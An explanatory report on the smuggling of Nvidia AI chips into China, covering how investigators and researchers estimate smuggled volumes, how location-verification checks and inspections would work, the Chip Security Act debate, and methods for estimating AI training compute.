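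Sellers also advertise chips online. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines listings for H100s and H200s on three Chinese websites. Grunewald and Fist collected the listings with a program, read each one, and found 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or roughly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings as evidence that a market exists and don't rely on the total. Some listings are probably fake, two middlemen could be advertising the same chips, and the largest buyers are unlikely to shop on these sites.

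Job adverts and satellite images are useful mainly for checking other evidence. If a data centre advertises for an engineer to maintain H100s, it probably has some or expects to get them. A satellite image can show that the building exists, but not which chips are inside.

Interviews can reveal unpublished prices, order sizes and routes, though sellers have reasons to exaggerate. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

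In 2025, Financial Times reporters reviewed dozens of sales contracts, along with company filings, and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. They concluded that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. They also found that the B200, which Nvidia could not sell in China, was widely available there, according to The Standard's summary, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. A contract is better evidence than an advert because it names a price and a quantity, but the parties may still fail to deliver.

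Company registers help investigators find out who owns the companies that buy chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. Some such companies had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), an agency report on the same investigation. Chinese ownership gives an investigator a reason to find out where the chips went next, but it doesn't by itself make these purchases smuggling, because a sale inside the United States is not an export.

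### Deciding which records belong together

A reporter can check a few companies by hand. For thousands, investigators use entity resolution software. The four records below are invented.

| Source | Company as written | Director | Address as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs data | TEAL HARBOUR COMPUTE S/B | none given | Lvl 12, 8 Jln Kenari |
| Company register | Teal Harbour Compute Sdn. Bhd. | Tan Wei Ming | Level 12, 8 Jalan Kenari |
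| Company register | Lantern Nine Trading Sdn. Bhd. | Tan Wei Ming | Level 12, 8 Jalan Kenari |
| Company register | Kenari Dental Imaging Sdn. Bhd. | Tan Wei Ming | Level 12, 8 Jalan Kenari |

Suppose a company called Teal Harbour imports 40 AI servers into Malaysia, and a month later another company, Lantern Nine, sends 40 crates of "computer parts" to Hong Kong. An investigator wants to know whether the two companies are connected.

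The program first standardises the text by converting it to lower case and expanding abbreviations such as "S/B" and "Jln". Chinese names need extra care, because the same characters can have several spellings in Latin letters, and different names can have the same spelling. After standardisation, the first two rows match, and the program merges them into one company.

Next, the program finds candidate pairs. A million records make about 500 billion possible pairs, so it compares only records that have something in common, such as a postcode or the first letters of a name. This avoids nearly all the comparisons, but the program will miss a true match if the two records have none of these things in common.

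It then scores each pair. For Teal Harbour and Lantern Nine, it has to decide whether the two directors called Tan Wei Ming are the same person. For each field, let m be the chance that the records agree if they describe one person, and u the chance that they agree if they describe two different people. If the fields are independent of each other, then

odds of a match = starting odds × (m/u for the name) × (m/u for the address).

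Suppose the odds that two records match start at 1 to 10,000. The name agrees in 90% of true matches, and one other director in 500 has the same name, so agreement on the name multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.002 = 450. The address agrees in 60% of true matches and one in 1,000 false ones, so agreement on the address multiplies them by 0.6/0.001 = 600. If both agree, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

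Finally, the program links the accepted matches into a network of people and companies, connected by directorships, addresses and shipments. Teal Harbour and Lantern Nine remain separate companies, connected through Tan. The investigator now has good reason to ask whether the 40 crates contained the 40 servers.

The program also gives a 96% probability that Tan runs Kenari Dental Imaging. This is too high, because Level 12 is the office of an agent that registers companies for its clients, and one director in 20 in the district uses that address. Raising u for the address from 0.001 to 0.05 cuts the address ratio from 600 to 12 and the probability of a match to 35%. Dates of birth settle the question, since the directors of Teal Harbour and Lantern Nine have the same one, while the dental company's director is twelve years younger.

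Without those checks, the program would have merged the records of two different people. The dental company may have bought two AI servers to process scans, but in the merged network it would look like another front company. If a journalist published the network, the company could lose its bank or its suppliers over a coincidence of names. Many programs also merge records in chains. If A matches B and B matches C, they treat A and C as the same even if A and C have little in common. One mistaken match can therefore join two large, unrelated groups of companies.

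Even a correct link between a company and a military procurement network does not establish that the company handled a restricted chip. Costello maps 374 organisations involved in Chinese military procurement, including army units, universities, shell companies and ordinary commercial suppliers. Some of the companies that WireScreen identified had bid to supply uncontrolled goods as well as controlled ones.

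### Bloomberg's trail to Xinjiang

Bloomberg's 2025 investigation of planned data centres in western China began with routine paperwork. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data centres that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, all the companies said in their investment plans that they aimed to acquire H100s and H200s, which the United States restricted at the time.

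Bloomberg also reviewed tenders and corporate filings, which helped to separate active projects from those that were only planned. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had issued tenders, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware reported that the developers planned to put about 70% of the computing power, or some 80,500 chips, in a single state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

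Software could have done most of this document research. A program can download the approvals, search them for chip names, extract the quantities and match each developer to its corporate filings. It would also have to recognise when an approval and a later tender describe the same project, to avoid counting the chips twice. A reporter would still need to read the main documents, since a table might give a project's final size when only the first phase has approval.

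An employee at one of the largest investors in the Yiwu area said that Chinese AI start-ups, including DeepSeek, had expressed interest in the project. Approval documents would not record that interest and, more importantly, could not show whether anyone had obtained the chips. To find that out, someone would have to see the servers or persuade a supplier to talk.

US officials doubted that China could get so many banned chips, and Bloomberg estimated that buying them on the black market would cost billions of dollars. Developers may also have exaggerated their plans to win cheap land and electricity. The 115,000 is therefore best understood as the number of chips developers said they wanted, so adding it to an estimate of smuggled chips would be a mistake.

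### How Grunewald and Fist reached 140,000

Adding up the known cases would undercount smuggled chips because successful smugglers try to avoid detection. Grunewald and Fist therefore modeled the market. Their median estimate is that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but they think the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Most of the estimate comes from a simple multiplication:

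chips smuggled in a year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor.

Grunewald and Fist based their estimate of the number of vendors on the roughly 70 sellers that the Wall Street Journal had found, which was similar to the number in their own search. Some sellers might be fake or run several shops, and others might not advertise, so Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double that. Their 90% range is 38 to 150. They assumed that vendors sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips each per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

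A Monte Carlo simulation combined these ranges. It drew a number of vendors and a sales figure at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of possible totals.

A hand calculation gives nearly the same answer. If both inputs are lognormal, which suits quantities that could easily be several times larger or smaller than expected, the median of each is the square root of the product of the low and high ends of its range. That gives about 75 vendors selling 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. If the sales figures are a 95% range, as Epoch treats them in its own version of the model, 90% of the totals fall between about 19,000 and 750,000. Epoch gives the published range as 17,000 to 772,000.

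Most of that width comes from uncertainty about sales per vendor. The upper end of the range is about four times the lower end for the number of vendors, but 59 times for sales per vendor. If researchers learned that the average vendor sold exactly 1,565 chips a year, the range for the total would shrink to between 59,000 and 235,000. Learning the exact number of vendors would help much less, leaving a range of about 21,000 to 650,000.

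The sales assumption is also the easiest to dispute. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips. They assume higher sales because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have escaped attention. Both are good reasons, but most of the difference between 15,000 and 140,000 depends on how much weight they get.

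In the model's second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts and buy directly from chip or server makers. The model assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 4,000 diverted chips, and the highest give 990,000. The model assigns only a 20% probability to smugglers using this route alongside the first in 2024, and another 5% to its whole framework being wrong.

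In October 2023, the same two researchers gave a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate is eleven times as high. The reports available in 2023 mostly described smugglers moving tens of chips at a time, while those from 2024 described brokers selling hundreds or thousands. The earlier figure was a forecast, so the difference between it and the later estimate doesn't measure how fast smuggling grew.

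### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026 that covers smuggling through the end of 2025 and counts computing power in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, defines this unit as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as more than two. The unit matters because smugglers switched to faster chips in 2025, so computing power grew faster than the number of chips.

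Epoch starts with a list of public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two unproven cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch discounts the allegations because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

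Taking the midpoints of Epoch's discounts leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by the share of smuggling that people detect gives the total:

- at 80% detection, about 190,000;
- at 25%, Epoch's median assumption, about 600,000;
- at 10%, about 1.5 million.

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this assumption explains most of the spread. The evidence for it is thin. Epoch chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that detecting smuggled shipments is easier than stopping them, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments too. The report also gives the upper end of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

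As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the market, multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist did. It assumed that resellers journalists could find handled a median of 82% of the trade, and scaled up for the rest. The resulting median was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and arrived at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

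The blended range looks more precise than it should. Its lower end is higher than that of either estimate alone, because averaging random draws from two distributions cancels out some of the extremes. This averaging is reasonable when the errors are independent, but several of the same cases appear in both estimates, and a false story about one of them would distort both.

The agreement between research groups is also weaker evidence than it appears, because their estimates are partly based on one another. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 starts from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch's second method uses their model and several of their inputs. The table uses Epoch's comparison.

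| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | chips | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | chips | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | chips | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | chips | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| ChinaTalk, including 2024 | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
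| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the top of Epoch's range they make up most of it. If the bottom of the range is right, smuggling is a secondary source, and investigators or reporters have already uncovered most of the smuggling.

### Licensed and rented chips

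Smuggling is only one way for Chinese companies to use American AI chips. Before April 2025 they could import the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and Epoch estimates that they bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents of it. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200s could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so full use of the rule would bring in more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The rule also makes new Chinese tenders for H200s harder to interpret as evidence of smuggling.

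Companies can also use chips that stay outside China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. No chips entered China in this account, so it does not belong in the totals above. Epoch leaves out such overseas computing and noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed it, subject to restrictions on users and uses. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence to supply chips to the larger data centres that offer such computing.

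### Nvidia's objections and other doubts

Nvidia has responded to many of these reports by arguing that large-scale smuggling makes little business sense. It told Reuters that building data centres from smuggled products is technically and financially inefficient because the company provides service and support only for authorised products. PC Gamer, covering the Financial Times investigation, noted that Nvidia had also dismissed some smuggling claims as "tall tales".

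The argument about support is more convincing for a site with 80,500 chips, where parts fail all the time, than for a university with eight. Reporting from 2024 is also evidence against its implication that smuggled chips should be expensive or hard to get. Grunewald and Fist found that prices in China were not much higher than legal US prices, and that buyers waited weeks, not months. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls, though it has also said that illicit trade would burden its business.

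Grunewald and Fist admit that they probably underestimated the difficulties of large-scale smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the total is above 300,000 H100-equivalents. But if its estimate based on diversion cases follows a lognormal distribution, there is about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

More interviews or listings would narrow these ranges only slowly, since nobody knows how many smugglers avoid both reporters and police. Grunewald and Fist instead propose a reporting rule for anyone who sells or moves more than 100 controlled servers or similar items within three months, if the deal involves a foreign company or location. The owner would send BIS the serial numbers, the new owner's name and the new address. If owners told the truth, BIS could then count some of the chips that researchers now estimate.

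## Checking where chips are after delivery

Under the reporting rule that Grunewald and Fist propose, BIS would learn where a seller said its chips were going, but not whether the new owner later moved them. Ordinary sales records have the same weakness. Each sale is another opportunity for smuggling, and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

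Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the licence applications and export filings BIS holds show what a company has received over time, not what it has now. If a cloud company in Malaysia received 3,000 chips and then sold 1,000 to a neighbour, the files would still show 3,000. Nvidia and the server makers have limited legal reason to find out about such a sale, because they aren't liable for a reseller's diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it. Resellers are liable, but BIS may need another government's help to see their records.

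### Registers, reports and inspections

A chip register would be a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and site. If owners had to update it whenever a chip moved, software could check for contradictions, such as one serial number at two sites or more chips at an address than its power supply could run. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a register that covers sales between foreign companies as well as exports from the United States, though they doubt that every government would cooperate.

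BIS requires Data Center Validated End Users, operators it has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, to keep inventory logs and report every six months. Its general record-keeping rules don't require such logs from anyone else. A Validated End User that lost a chip the day after one report would have almost six months before the next was due, and a dishonest owner could keep the missing chip on the list indefinitely.

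Someone therefore has to compare the register with the hardware, but inspectors needn't check every chip. If a tenth of a site's chips are missing and an inspector looks for 30 chosen at random from the register, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of noticing. If only 1% are missing, the chance of noticing falls to 26%. The sample has to come from the register because any chip picked from the racks is present. Inspectors also need to confirm that the servers work, because US prosecutors allege that smugglers have replaced real servers with dummies.

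Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald propose reserving them for high-risk exports. They describe two cheaper substitutes. In a video inspection, staff walk through the data centre with a camera while an auditor tells them which racks to open, although AI-generated video has made this less trustworthy. In a return request, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had already sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time.

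Researchers disagree about how well return requests would work. Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as high, while CSET concludes that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. CSET compared five kinds of method (physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation) and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message met all four criteria.

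### Measuring distance by delay

The delay-based check, also called ping-based location verification, works because no signal can travel faster than light. It needs a trusted server at a known location, often called a landmark server, and a chip with a secret key in its hardware. The check has four steps.

1. The server sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
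3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key, and converts the time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be unpredictable, or the owner could have the chip sign its answers in advance and leave them on an ordinary computer near the server. Because the signal has to travel in both directions,

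distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious official could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case part of the route isn't fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

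A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, whether in Shenzhen or in the building next door. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it can't prove that the chip has left.

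The position of the servers matters because a reply time shows only how far away a chip could be at most. A server in Tokyo, about 5,300 km from Singapore, could not confirm that a chip was in Singapore rather than Shenzhen, because even a perfect reply from Singapore would take 53 milliseconds and Shenzhen is closer to Tokyo. A server right beside a data centre 150 km from a forbidden border would need the reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to show that the chip had not crossed the border.

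Several servers can narrow the area further, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a program that estimates the chip's position by finding the point that best fits all the delays. This estimate is more informative than a set of overlapping circles, which depend only on the maximum speed of a signal. It is also less certain, because it relies on assumptions about how the network normally behaves, and an owner may be able to interfere with the network. The paper describes such methods as one source of evidence among several, insufficient on their own.

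All of this assumes that the servers are where their operator thinks they are, that nobody has tampered with them, and that only the chip has its key. If someone with physical access could extract the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their prototype had promising results, re-identifying up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands.

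Finally, the check works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it can't follow the chip through a port or a warehouse. US authorities have partly filled this gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### What it would cost and how accurate it is

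Much of the public case for the delay-based check comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The study argues that regulators could use location data to decide where to investigate and to find missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald use its cost figures, which are less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The server range matches 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, figures that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. The top of that range is about a tenth of what BIS currently spends on enforcement, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip makers to run the servers.

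CSET also found the delay-based check cost-effective. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than the check did. The simulations may not reflect real enforcement, however. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the check still has serious limitations and that inspections would remain useful for following up.

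There is less evidence from real hardware. Developers have run a rudimentary version on H100s, which shows that these chips can take part in such a check, but Avellar and Grunewald give no measured error for it. The accuracy figure in circulation, about 20 miles at best, is from CSET, as reported second-hand in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays greatly affect accuracy at that scale. With an error of 20 miles, a check could still tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but it could not separate Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait, or two data centres in the same district.

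### Nvidia's own software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. The software relied on the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip is processing it. Because customers could choose whether to install it, smugglers would not do so, though an honest company might install it to reassure the authorities.

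On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It combines server telemetry with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to check products at customers' sites.

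This goes further than anything Nvidia had done before, but it leaves gaps. It wouldn't cover a trading company that buys servers to resell them, because such a company isn't a neocloud. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, didn't list the models covered, and didn't explain what would happen to an operator that refused. It also reports that only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation, the signed proof of identity that Fleet Intelligence relies on. That would exclude the H100 and H200, which are involved in much of the publicly reported smuggling.

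Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and four House members from both parties followed six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that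 the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

The version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 called for a security mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip could be exported. The committee's revision, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, instead calls for a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose this requirement. It could choose the delay-based check, which could lead to a worldwide network of landmark servers, or accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, which might add only paperwork and visits.

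Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The wording allows that, but it also leaves Commerce free to order surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but it had a good chance of passing soon. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, *Tech* (2026), listed it with two other chip bills that the Senate's version was expected to include. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures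 for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one needed to attach the three bills. Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it.

### Objections and replies

The chip industry has questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's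 account more believable, at least for newer chips.

Trade associations have also asked for validation at "global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That is a fair objection to a demand for complete proof, but a trial on a few thousand chips in several countries would still be possible before the deadline. If its error rates were published, it would provide better evidence than either side's assurances.

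The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a compulsory location feature would give attackers a new way into important systems. How serious this risk is depends on what the feature can do. Avellar and Grunewald propose a limited connection to the rest of the chip, used only to answer challenges. IAPS says regulators might one day be able to lock chips remotely. An attacker who gained control of that function could shut down a data centre.

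Remote shutdown also worries the Chinese authorities. Schneier (2025) recounts in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, saying that American experts had revealed tracking and shutdown functions in the company's chips. Chinese suspicion does little harm for chips that are barred from China anyway, and may even discourage smugglers' customers. It matters more for the H200s that Nvidia can now sell there under licence.

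Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier that doesn't track its products. The CAIS Action Fund replies that demand far exceeds supply, citing estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make only 200,000 AI chips a year while Chinese customers wanted 1.8 million H20s. These figures suggest that Nvidia would have found other buyers at the time, but they are little help in predicting what a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf would do in a few years if Chinese chips became plentiful.

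The delay-based check raises fewer privacy concerns than most kinds of monitoring because the challenge and the reply contain nothing about the owner's data or models. Avellar and Grunewald class the method as non-invasive. Fleet Intelligence raises more concerns because it also uses telemetry, which can reveal something about what a chip is doing.

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that a banned user may still have remote access to a chip in a permitted place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters can reply that location checks were never meant to identify users, and that confirming where most chips are would let investigators focus on the rest.

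### When a chip does not answer

The new owner of a smuggled chip can keep it from contacting the landmark servers, so they are unlikely to receive a signed reply from Shenzhen. In practice, the sign of smuggling would be a missing reply, which also has many innocent causes. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to hardware faults, and power cuts, network faults and servers in storage would cause more missing replies.

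Software can sort these cases by checking repair records for chips that have stopped responding, waiting to see which ones respond again, and prioritising a case if 300 chips in one building stop responding in the same week. It can't establish where those chips are, so an official has to decide whether to accept the owner's explanation, ask for a video inspection, send one of BIS's few officers abroad, or hold up the company's next licence. A wrong decision could waste an officer's trip or delay a lawful customer's licence because of a broken cable.

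If chips locked themselves after missing a check, there would be no need to wait for an official to act, but a network failure that caused a missed check would also shut them down. Someone would still have to set the time limit for checks, hear the owner's appeal and decide whether to unlock the chips.

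## Counting computing power and training runs

Even a perfect location check would confirm only that a chip is in Malaysia, not how much work it has done there or for whom. To find that out, regulators have to distinguish capacity, the most computation a group of chips could do, from use, the computation they actually did. A thousand H100s have the same capacity whether they spend the year training a model or sit unplugged in a warehouse.

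An analyst can estimate the FLOP in a training run from TPP, which measures capacity, only by knowing how long the chips ran and how much of that capacity they used. Electricity use provides part of this information. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. But a chip also draws a good deal of power while it waits for data, so high electricity use doesn't prove that the chips were computing at full speed.

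### Two estimates of the same run

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain the EU's AI Act to developers. One starts from the model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

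Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6.

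The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. It never reaches 100%, because chips wait for memory, for other chips and for repairs. The Commission assumes 50% in one of its examples, and 40% is a common assumption for large runs.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer used 2,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and dividing by 16 gives a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate is

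2,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In this invented example, the estimates agree to within a few per cent. They rely on different information, so an auditor with both sets of figures can check one against the other. If the developer's records showed 4,000 chips instead of 2,000, either the run was very inefficient or the developer left some training out of its report.

The Commission's annex gives worked examples for eight real, unnamed models, but uses only one method for each, so it doesn't test how closely the methods agree. The examples do show that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. A language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 1.7 times as much as one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used eleven times as much data.

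### What widens the error

An outsider may know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but still has to guess the other inputs to a compute estimate. The four estimates below all assume 2,000 H100s used for 90 days.

| Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16-bit | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 16-bit | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 16-bit | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

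The number format matters so much because an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of bit length. The top and bottom rows fall on opposite sides of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Real runs often mix formats, and 8-bit work may achieve lower utilisation, so the true figure could lie between them. TPP avoids this problem because halving the bit length doubles the speed, which leaves the chip's rating the same.

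Sparse models cause larger errors in the model-based estimate. A sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the parameters in use and 6 × 10²⁵ with all of them, so an analyst who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 20.

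Very long texts cause the opposite error, an undercount, because the model also spends operations comparing each token with earlier ones. The Commission's guidelines treat these extra operations as negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens that the model reads at once. Almost any language model would pass that test. In the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite for the formula, the test uses the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token, instead of the number of parameters. For a model with a width of 8,192, the extra operations add about 8% to the formula's count when the model reads 8,192 tokens at once, and about 133% when it reads 131,072. Developers usually train on such long texts only for a short stage, which limits the error.

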